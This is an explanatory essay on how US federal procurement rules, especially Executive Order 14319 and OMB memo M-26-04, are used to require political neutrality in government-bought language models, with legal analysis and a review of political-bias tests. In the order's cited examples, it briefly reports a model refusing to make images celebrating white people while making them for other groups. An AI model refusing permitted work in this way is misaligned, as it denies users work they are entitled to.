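# Federal Procurement as a Way to Regulate AI Model Behavior Without Legislation

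## How a presidential order becomes a contract term for an AI model

Federal procurement is how US government agencies buy goods and services under contract. Their purchases now include large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text that answer prompts in ordinary language. Agencies use them to summarize reports, track internal programs and help deliver benefits, according to Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). Congress has passed no law on how these models must answer, but since 2024 two administrations have set rules for this by writing them into the terms on which agencies buy. This raises the question of whether the executive branch may use its purchasing decisions to shape how AI models behave without legislation.

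An agency that orders trucks can require a certain kind of brake without a new statute. Setting requirements for an LLM is less straightforward because the model produces text, some of it on politically contested subjects, so a requirement can amount to an official view of what is true or fair. The developer may also sell the same model to other customers, in which case the government's requirements also affect people who aren't party to the contract.

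### From the White House to the contracting officer

The President starts the process with an executive order, which instructs the agencies he heads, not companies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns the order into a memorandum that is binding on agencies. Each agency then rewrites its purchasing procedures. An agency contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, change and end contracts, puts the required terms into the solicitation (the request for offers) and then into the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the whole government and negotiates deals that other agencies can order from.

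The vendor may be the company that trained the model, but it is often a reseller or a software firm that has built someone else's model into its own product.

A company takes on a duty only when it signs a contract, and OMB memos govern agencies, not contractors. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that to bind contractors, the government typically needs a provision in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, or in the rules with which individual agencies supplement it. Formal rulemaking takes time, so an agency may also use a class deviation, an authorized departure from its codified contracting rules for a class of contracts. Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines* identifies a further obstacle, which is that one part of the FAR carries out a statutory preference for buying commercial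 products on streamlined terms. Most LLMs are commercial products, so every special condition on them works against that preference.

In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress told OMB to find a way to bring AI contracts into line with federal guidance on AI use, and OMB cited the Act as a basis for its purchasing memos of 2024 and April 2025. The standards for a model's answers, however, came from the executive branch.

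### What the 2025 memos kept and what they dropped

President Biden's OMB issued two memos in 2024. The first, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), covered how agencies use AI. It set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. These practices included an impact assessment, a test under realistic conditions, an independent evaluation and continuing monitoring. An agency that could not meet them by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

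The second memo, M-24-18, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), applied those duties to purchasing. It also set terms for general-purpose generative AI bought for use across an agency. Vendors had to use best practices against "toxic, false, illegal, violent, or otherwise harmful content", label lifelike synthetic images, audio and video as AI-made, and document their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output). Federal contract terms about the content of a model's output therefore predate the dispute over "woke AI". For AI that affected rights or safety, agencies had to ask vendors to commit to reporting serious incidents, normally within 72 hours, and, where appropriate, the results of tests for algorithmic discrimination.

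On April 3, 2025, President Trump's OMB replaced both memos. M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced M-24-10. OMB kept most of the earlier requirements, including chief AI officers, an interagency council, public inventories of AI uses, impact assessments, and testing before deployment. It merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", gave agencies a year to document the minimum practices, and exempted pilot projects of limited scale and duration.

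Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) compared the two memos and found that the new one dropped several duties. Agencies no longer had to give the public notice in plain language or let people opt out of AI decisions. Instead of looking for discriminatory effects and reducing them in advance, agencies only had to document possible effects and offer an appeal afterward. The test for waivers is the same in both memos, though Langevin calls the new one more permissive. A chief AI officer may waive a practice that would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

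The purchasing memo changed more. M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), keeps the safeguards against dependence on a single vendor. Agencies must still run independent evaluations on data they choose themselves, which the vendor should not see. The memo adds a policy of buying American-made AI. Brookings also describes the ban on training commercial models with agency data as new, though M-24-18 already listed such a ban among its best practices. OMB dropped the section on generative AI, which included the terms on harmful content and watermarks and the suggested paperwork on energy use. It also dropped the 72-hour incident reports.

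Observers disagree on how much this changed. Brookings found the continuity "more striking than the change", and Perkins Coie also saw the foundations of the earlier framework intact. The White House described its memos as a fundamental shift in perspective and direction, in text carried by Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, and PilieroMazza's *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies* also called M-25-22 a significant shift. The first view is right about offices and procedures, but the second has the better case on model behavior, because OMB had removed nearly every term about what a generative model should or should not produce. Less than four months later, the President added new terms that reflected different politics.

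### Executive Order 14319

The White House issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. The order allows agencies to buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

Truth-seeking means a model answers truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history first, and admit that it is unsure when the reliable evidence has gaps or conflicts. Ideological neutrality means the model is a nonpartisan tool and does not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them.

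The President gave three examples of what he meant, without naming the models. One had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for people of other races. A third produced the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

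The order's requirements are milder than its title. The President told OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid over-prescription, and make exceptions as appropriate for national security systems. (For military uses, the Pentagon has pressed for a separate term, "any lawful use", which would override vendors' own usage policies.) OMB also had to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing such things as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. This follows from the exception for judgments that users can readily see, which lets a developer keep a contested editorial choice if it discloses it. OMB was also told to avoid demanding model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output. The penalty clause is harsher. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor broke its terms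 and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

The order's legal theory rests mostly on one sentence, in which the President wrote that government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work on the private market, but that as a buyer it has a duty to turn down models that put an ideological agenda ahead of the truth. He was relying on the government's freedom to choose what it buys, not on a power to regulate. Constitutional objections to the order begin by doubting that buying and regulating can be separated so clearly.

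### M-26-04

OMB had 120 days to write the guidance and took three weeks longer, issuing M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025. The word "woke" appears in the memo only in the order's title, and OMB's restatement of the neutrality principle leaves out the order's words "such as DEI". Axios said the guidance read more like the government's treatment of any high-risk contract.

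The memo covers any LLM that an agency procures, including one built into other software, regardless of how the agency deploys or modifies it. It does not bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administrative purposes and models that agencies obtain under a free open-source license, though agencies should still do their own checks on those models. For image and voice tools, agencies follow the guidance "where practicable". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that this is odd, since the order's complaint about historical figures concerned images.

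In every solicitation for an LLM the agency must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for end users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

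None of the four obliges a vendor to test its model for political bias. Bias testing comes up only in the enhanced disclosures, which an agency may request if its planned use calls for them, such as when the public will use the model. The agency can then ask for the results of bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask about system prompts, content filters, red-teaming, any training done abroad, and the controls the product gives the agency. It can ask what the developer changed to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one, which would include American states. A vendor that did not build the model may have to disclose what it altered.

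A reseller may not have these answers. OMB conceded that the information available will depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate through the reseller, and it left it to agencies to account for this.

The memo also instructs agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. This strengthens the disclosures and supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring warns that failing a material requirement could also expose a vendor to liability under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. The firm calls the memo the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, but says it is limited because it does not prohibit the purchase of any particular model.

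Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend. Hickok considers this a massive loophole, because the government had already signed with most of the large developers. xAI had an 18-month contract from September 2025 to supply its Grok model at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI's $1 contract ran until August 2026. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, including a way for staff to report violations. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise, so a vendor negotiating a long contract cannot know whether the policy will last as long as the contract.

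### One department's version

The Department of Energy issued its instructions on May 8, 2026, about two months after the deadline. Its acquisition letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), gives contracting officers a procedure and a ready-made clause. The officer first determines whether a purchase includes AI and records the finding. If it does, the office requesting the product completes an impact assessment. A high-impact system also needs written agreement from the chief AI officer, as well as legal and cybersecurity review. The solicitation must then require a plan for testing and reducing bias, which OMB had made optional.

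The clause also rewords the neutrality requirement. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the system may not "systematically favor or disfavor" a party, an ideology or a point of view. The clause no longer mentions DEI, and its general duty no longer depends on what developers intended. A vendor must test for systematic bias on government-approved test suites, re-verify compliance every year, and give notice before material changes to the model that could affect its neutrality. If the department finds systematic bias, the vendor must fix it at its own expense through "model or configuration adjustments". A vendor that does not may lose payment, get a poor performance record or lose the contract. The clause has no term on decommissioning costs, although the President had told agencies to include one.

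The clause applies to AI systems generally and passes down to subcontractors at every tier, so it might bind a developer that sells only through resellers. But the letter covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant function, a threshold that M-26-04 does not include. For now, the letter also excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories, because, the department said, the policy is difficult to apply to research. Other agencies can write their own clauses, and GSA has one for LLMs.

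### Whether the government's terms reach everyone else

A purchasing rule binds only the parties to the contract, but it could change what the public gets. Training a model is expensive, so a developer has reason to train one and sell it to all its customers. If the developer meets a federal buyer's request for different behavior by further training that shared model, every user receives the result. Brookings expects federal AI rules to affect the private sector in this way over time, because vendors "rarely maintain separate standards" for public and private clients. A legal article on Mondaq, *OMB Issues New Guidance on Acquisition of AI in the Federal Government*, had similarly predicted that the Biden memo, M-24-18, would influence industry standards as products conformed to it. Crowell & Moring makes the same point, citing the US government's position as the world's largest purchaser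 of goods and services.

These are forecasts and general observations about buying power. None of them identifies a public model whose answers changed because of a federal contract term, and there are reasons to expect less spillover than they suggest. A developer can easily adjust a system prompt or an output filter for one customer without changing the underlying model, and the Energy Department's clause expressly allows configuration changes as a remedy. Under the order, disclosure can partly substitute for retraining, and many developers already published at least some of the documents in M-26-04's minimum tier. The government also has less financial leverage than it appears to when agencies pay a dollar or less. A developer that changes its main product for such a contract presumably wants later sales or wants to avoid the embarrassment of exclusion.

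Hickok notes that the public cannot see what "government versions" of their models companies have supplied, or the results of any tests that agencies ran on them. Without both versions to compare, outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed its model for all users or only for the government.

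## Whether the President may require neutral models, and what the First Amendment allows

A vendor that objects to a neutrality clause can argue that the President had no authority to require it, or that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts usually consider authority first, because if they can decide the case on that question, they don't have to make a constitutional ruling.

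### The procurement statute

In Executive Order 14319 the President cited no particular statute, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Earlier presidents who attached conditions to contracts mostly relied on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. Congress passed the Act to create an "economical and efficient system" of federal buying, and the Act lets the President issue the policies he considers necessary to carry it out. Most of the litigation is about how closely a policy must be linked to economy and efficiency.

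In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted a fairly loose link between a President's contracting rules and economy and efficiency. To slow inflation, President Carter had barred companies from contracts above $5 million unless they followed his wage and price guidelines. No statute let him impose mandatory controls, and the unions argued that he was doing so anyway. The court required only a "sufficiently close nexus" with economy and efficiency, and found one because price restraint would tend to lower the government's own costs. It also reasoned that the guidelines were not really mandatory, since nobody has a right to a government contract. The majority added that it was not writing the President "a blank check".

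In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down President Clinton's order barring agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Clinton reasoned that such companies deliver less reliably. Federal labor law allows employers to hire permanent replacements, and the court held that Clinton could not use contracts to take that right away. It rejected the government's argument that it was acting like any other buyer, because the order applied to all contracts above $100,000 and would have changed labor relations across much of the economy.

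Courts then split over President Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. By early 2022 the order was already under a nationwide injunction, as District Judge Jeffrey Brown noted in a related Texas case. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the mandate. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Congress had let the President make government purchasing efficient, not make contractors' workforces healthier. The Fifth and Eleventh said so large a step needed clearer permission from Congress. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023, but Biden ended it within weeks, the court vacated its decision as moot, and the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

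Executive Order 14319 has a better chance of surviving under these cases than the vaccine mandate had. It concerns the product the government buys, and an agency that summarizes reports with an inaccurate model has bought a worse product. It doesn't obviously contradict a statute the way Clinton's order contradicted labor law. The President also addressed it to agency heads, whom he supervises. The D.C. Circuit relied on that supervisory power in *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), when it upheld President George W. Bush's order on labor agreements in federally funded construction.

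Truth-seeking is easier to justify on these grounds than neutrality. An agency that uses a model to sort invoices gains little if the model is even-handed about affirmative action, yet the order covers every LLM that agencies buy. The President argued that ideology can distort "the quality and accuracy of the output", but he made no finding about cost. A court that follows *Kahn* would probably accept his argument anyway, though the Fifth or Eleventh Circuit might not.

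### Executive Order 14398 as a test

Two pending lawsuits may show how much of *Kahn* survives. In March 2026 the President signed Executive Order 14398, which bars contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". The order concerns how companies treat people, not AI, but it reaches contracts by a similar route. Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398* (2026) reports that the council that maintains the FAR issued a model class deviation on April 17. Agencies had to put the new clause into contracts from April 24, including contracts for commercial products, and try to add it to existing ones by July 24. If a contractor refuses, the contracting officer must consider ending the contract. Contractors must also acknowledge that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act.

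Groups representing university faculty and minority business owners sued in federal court in Maryland on April 20. Under the 1949 Act, they appear to argue only that the False Claims Act acknowledgment has too little to do with economy and efficiency. That argument could carry over to AI contracts, because OMB's memo M-26-04 also tells agencies to label their requirements as material to payment. Greenberg Traurig raises a broader concern that the President's claims that DEI programs cause inefficiency and raise the government's costs may not be enough to support the order. Executive Order 14319 makes no claim of that kind.

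On October 14, 2026, Judge Adam Abelson refused to block the order while the case continues, according to *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (Wiessner, 2026). He read the order as prohibiting only intentional discrimination by race or ethnicity, which federal law already prohibits. Both that article and Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* describe a ruling about free speech, and neither reports a decision on the 1949 Act.

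Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., have a separate case in the same court. Their attorneys general object that contractors have to work out for themselves which activities might bring a penalty (Miller, 2026, *Lawsuit targets Trump administration’s anti-DEI federal contract policies*). The administration has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the order falls within "well-settled law" (Law360, *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*).

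Abelson's ruling gives defenders of the AI order only limited help. He could uphold the diversity clause because he read it as repeating an existing prohibition. No general federal law forbids a developer to build a partisan chatbot, so a court couldn't uphold the neutrality clause on the same ground. It would have to find that the government is merely choosing a product.

### What a buyer may ask of a speaker

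The government may take sides when it speaks, since elections are supposed to change what it says. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, infers that it may also take sides when it buys tools for its own use. He made this argument on a podcast, Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta's *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (2025). In a written analysis quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, he called the order "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable, "if imperfectly articulated".

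The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits this freedom by barring the government from conditioning a benefit, including a contract, on giving up a constitutional right. Three Supreme Court cases show roughly where the limit lies.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the government paid clinics for family planning services and barred them from counseling patients about abortion within the funded project. The Court upheld the rule 5–4, reasoning that the government had only chosen what to fund and that a clinic could still offer abortion counseling through a separate program with other money.

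In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), by contrast, the Court struck down a requirement that groups taking federal money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. It did so because a group that adopts a policy holds it in all its work, including work the government doesn't fund. The Court held that Congress may set conditions that define the program it funds, but may not use the program's money to control speech outside it.

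In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler criticized the county board, and the board ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, though courts must weigh the government's interests as a buyer against the contractor's interest in speaking.

Suppose a developer trains one model, runs a public chatbot on it, and sells a version to the Department of Veterans Affairs to answer questions about benefits. If the department requires its own version not to take sides on affirmative action, *Rust* covers the case, because the developer can still let its public chatbot take sides. If the department instead buys only from developers that keep every model they train neutral, the condition resembles the policy on prostitution, because it governs speech the government isn't buying and leaves the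 developer no separate outlet. If the contract contains only the permissible term but the department cancels it after the public chatbot mocks the President, the developer would rely on *Umbehr* and would have to show that the mockery was the reason for the cancellation.

Lower courts have drawn this line in recent disputes over diversity programs. The Labor Department had required grant recipients to certify that they ran no unlawful DEI programs, regardless of who paid for them. An Illinois court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it reached beyond the grants, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Federal Court Upholds Nationwide Injunction*. The lawyers who lost before Abelson in October took some comfort from the same distinction, saying he had confirmed that the contractor order covers only work on the contract containing the clause. But such victories can be short-lived.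 Abelson's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) blocked parts of two earlier anti-DEI orders, and the Fourth Circuit lifted that block a year later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block*.

The wording of Executive Order 14319 mostly fits the permissible version. Contracts must require that "the procured LLM" comply, and agencies must check the "LLMs procured by the agency". Two phrases are broader. Agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which covers training as well as the finished product. Developers also may not encode partisan judgments into "an LLM's outputs", in a sentence that doesn't mention procurement. But both phrases appear in a section on what agencies may procure, so the narrow reading is better. Courts would also lean toward it, because they try to avoid readings that make a rule unconstitutional.

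A rule limited to the delivered model could still affect a developer's public models if the developer can't practically keep them separate. This matters because the Court in *Rust* relied on the clinics' freedom to run a separate program. Rozenshtein accepts that large spillovers would support a First Amendment argument based on effects. He doesn't expect them, because it is hard to train a base model toward a specific political result and developers can adjust the system prompt instead, though he notes that he is not a machine learning engineer. Because his defense rests partly on this prediction, a court would want evidence of what developers actually did.

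The order's disclosure option raises a separate issue because the First Amendment also restricts forcing people to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Rozenshtein thinks a system prompt qualifies because it is a string of text, and a buyer can reasonably ask to see what it is buying. He is less sure about state proposals to make developers disclose safety risks, which he considers more speculative.

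### Viewpoint discrimination and the developer's voice

The opposing scholars focus on the order's political slant. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told TechCrunch that the order was clearly intended as viewpoint discrimination (*Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order*, 2025). He pointed out that the government had just signed a contract for xAI's Grok, which had recently called itself "MechaHitler". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in a Washington Post story republished by Jewish World Review that the President listed ideas to keep out of models, such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, but no right-leaning ones. Jain thought that imposing this view on private companies' tools could invite a First Amendment challenge, depending on how agencies did so.

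The list Jain objects to is in the order's preamble. Rozenshtein thinks the preamble and the operative sections read as if different people wrote them, and the operative sections, apart from the phrase "such as DEI", require neutrality in general. A court might still treat the preamble as evidence of motive. Motive matters a great deal if an agency punishes a vendor, as in *Umbehr*, but much less if the agency is selecting a tool that will speak for it, because the government may have its own viewpoint.

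Vagueness is a weaker ground for challenging a procurement rule than a criminal statute. In Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could turn into a weapon. A Brookings commentary recalls Justice Scalia's warning that vague laws invite arbitrary power, but Scalia was writing about a criminal statute. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), which concerned arts grants, the Court held that imprecise standards are less of a problem when the government acts as a patron. The government could make a similar argument about buying software. But the Court also warned in *Finley* against using subsidies to suppress disfavored viewpoints.

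The First Amendment argument assumes that the developer has speech to protect. People at the company choose the training data, write the guidelines for the model's behavior and reward some answers over others, which resembles editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to show as expression. But nobody at the company writes or approves each answer, and Justice Barrett wondered in *Moody* whether a platform is still expressing anything when it lets an AI tool decide what to show. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

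Simona Grossi, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, argues that a developer's published safety principles are its own speech, whether or not its model's outputs are. In *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), she proposes that judges require clear authority from Congress before the executive uses a discretionary power in a way that burdens speech. She developed the idea for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and accepts that the government may reject a company's terms and buy elsewhere. Her rule would therefore do little to limit ordinary purchasing decisions, though it would do much more to limit threats to a vendor's other business.

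The order itself gives some support to developers who argue that model outputs are expressive. The President complained that companies encode "ideological judgments" into outputs, and it is hard to argue that outputs contain a developer's judgments but express nothing.

### The conservative case and doubts on the right

Supporters of the order think that taxpayers should not pay for tools that give slanted answers. Their undisputed example is the altered pictures of the Founding Fathers that the President cited, which came from an image generator that Google released in February 2024. Google said it had overcorrected for a tendency to favor lighter-skinned people, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government*, an Associated Press story. The investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser, called the result "100% intentional". In both accounts, Google adjusted its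 product on purpose and the adjustment produced false pictures, but the accounts differ on whether this was a mistake or a political program.

David Sacks asked the conservative strategist Christopher Rufo to help define "woke". Rufo said he had also helped identify DEI ideas in the "operating constitutions" of AI systems, the written principles that guide them. In his summary of the order, reproduced in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025), Rufo describes what the government "will not purchase". Sacks described the coming contract language as a standard of accuracy and truthfulness. On this view the government has banned nothing, because a company can sell a different chatbot to everyone else, and even a federal vendor has the disclosure option. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called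 this "pretty light touch, frankly".

Some supporters hope the order will influence AI beyond what the government buys. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, where Rufo is a senior fellow, credited the White House with having "shifted the direction of artificial intelligence away from woke". At the signing, the President encouraged all American companies to join him in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in their technology. A challenger would quote these remarks because they fit poorly with the legal defense, which depends on the order leaving the rest of the market alone.

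R Street, a free-market think tank, doubts that the order conflicts with the First Amendment, since the order doesn't directly regulate how anyone builds a model. It objects to the precedent, because "bias" and "top-down" have no formal definition and each administration could target different speech. It also argues that the policy contradicts the administration's own view that government should stay out of platforms' speech decisions. R Street would rather Congress override state laws on algorithmic discrimination, because those bind private developers whether or not they sell to the government. RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) calls the order's principle "hard to disagree with" but, as its title indicates, would pursue it by other means.

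The precedent R Street fears already exists in part. Hills (2026) points out in *Ending the “Woke” Wars* that President Nixon's affirmative action mandate burdened contractors with comparably vague duties. Conservatives have objected to that kind of power for decades, which is a reason to take R Street's warning seriously.

### Civil liberties and civil rights objections

Despite its rhetoric, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agrees that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views. In a post that Techdirt republished as *President Trump’s War On “Woke AI” Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare*, it objects to using that power to influence what the public can get, and expects features built for lucrative contracts to "roll down to the user". Rozenshtein expects little spillover. He and the EFF agree on most of the law but disagree about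 engineering and business incentives.

The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) focuses more on threats. It describes a scenario in which a chatbot's answer offends the administration and goes viral, and officials then use federal contracts to demand changes. This could violate the First Amendment, but the cost of a long lawsuit might persuade the company to give in. The Brennan Center notes that the President had recently threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts after falling out with Elon Musk, then backed off. One could reply that the order says to avoid over-prescription. The Brennan Center acknowledges this "wiggle room" and thinks some companies may change their messaging more than their models. But this latitude offers limited protection from an angry official, and *Umbehr* helps only a company willing to sue.

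Civil rights groups worry about the order's effect on work against discrimination. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told the Associated Press that there is "no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. The AP also reported that the order pushes companies to give up years of effort against racial and gender bias. EFF argues that such a retreat would make models less accurate, which would defeat the order's stated aim. Chilson replied that the order doesn't require or forbid particular outputs and restricts only judgments that developers encode on purpose. His reading of the operative text is fair, but it is less reassuring to an engineer who deliberately corrects for unconscious bias, since the President named "unconscious bias" among the concepts he objects to.

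Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, compared the order to China's control of chatbots, though he called the American method "softer but still coercive". Chilson rejected the comparison, and the two systems do differ substantially. Chinese regulators approve models before release and require companies to filter banned subjects for all users. An American developer can ignore the order if it gives up federal sales.

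### Who could sue

Tech Policy Press reported in late July 2025 that nobody had yet challenged the AI order in court, but it expected someone to. The 2026 Maryland cases challenge the order on diversity programs, not the AI order. Rozenshtein had predicted that AI companies would not sue a customer to which they hope to sell very large systems.

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A vendor that lost a contract under a neutrality clause would have the clearest claim. A company that never had a contract would probably also have standing, but its case would be weaker on the merits because the Court in *Umbehr* left open whether its rule protects new bidders. In a 1993 case about contracts in Jacksonville, Florida, the Supreme Court held that a bidder is injured if a policy stops it from competing on equal terms, even if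 it might have lost anyway. A trade association could sue for its members, so that none of them would have to sue the government in its own name.

Ordinary users would struggle to sue because they would have to show that a public chatbot changed because of the government's terms and not for the developer's own reasons. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts lost because they couldn't trace particular removals to the officials. Chatbot users would find this even harder, since they rarely know what an answer would have been without the contract.

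A court challenge would have to come mainly from vendors, which have reason to avoid one. Lawfare observed in 2026 that contractors "rarely walk away from the customer" and prefer to fight over the terms. A vendor that dislikes a neutrality clause is therefore more likely to negotiate its wording than to challenge in court the President's power to require it.

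## Defining, testing and enforcing neutrality in a contract

An agency and a vendor negotiating a neutrality clause need to agree on what would violate it. This is hard because "neutral" has at least three meanings. It can mean that a model is accurate, so its factual statements match the evidence; that it is even-handed, so people on opposite sides of a dispute get equally good help; or that it refuses to take sides. The truth-seeking principle in Executive Order 14319 calls for accuracy, and the neutrality principle mixes the other two meanings.

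Even-handedness can conflict with accuracy. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism, and another asks for an essay arguing that they don't. Writing two equally persuasive essays would be even-handed, but accuracy requires adding a correction to the first. Refusing both requests avoids taking sides but treats a settled question as open. The conflict is milder on questions that facts alone can't decide, such as the death penalty.

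In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues found signs of the same conflict in training. They trained reward models, which score another model's answers, to prefer true statements to false ones, using data meant to be free of politics. The reward models then scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. It was largest on climate, energy and labor unions, and it shrank or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. This suggests that a developer who trains a model to be more truthful, the order's first principle, could make it less neutral, the second. It doesn't show that left-leaning statements are truer, since the training data may have carried a slant that the researchers missed.

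### What the tests measure

OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each question had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and declining to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative prompts did.

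OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That estimate counts all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles political topics.

*Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requested the same task from opposite political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic separately measured how often each model acknowledged counterarguments, and Llama 4 (31%) scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5 (28%). How an agency ranked these two models would therefore depend on whether it cared more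 about equal treatment or counterarguments.

Anthropic's grader, Sonnet 4.5, was one of the models being graded, so Anthropic repeated the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual pairs, while human raters agreed with each other only 85% of the time. With that much disagreement, the three points between first and fourth place don't mean much, though Llama 4's score is clearly lower. All of these models have successors, and a score for one version doesn't carry over to the next.

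Ordinary users see more slant than the companies' graders do. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant in most models, and asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. This is good evidence for the order's premise that the slant exists, although an answer can seem slanted to readers and still be accurate.

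Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral, because developers have to choose data, topics and framing, and each choice favors someone. They think developers can still approximate neutrality, for instance by presenting several reasonable views or disclosing a known slant. If they are right, a vendor could honestly promise only to try to make its model neutral.

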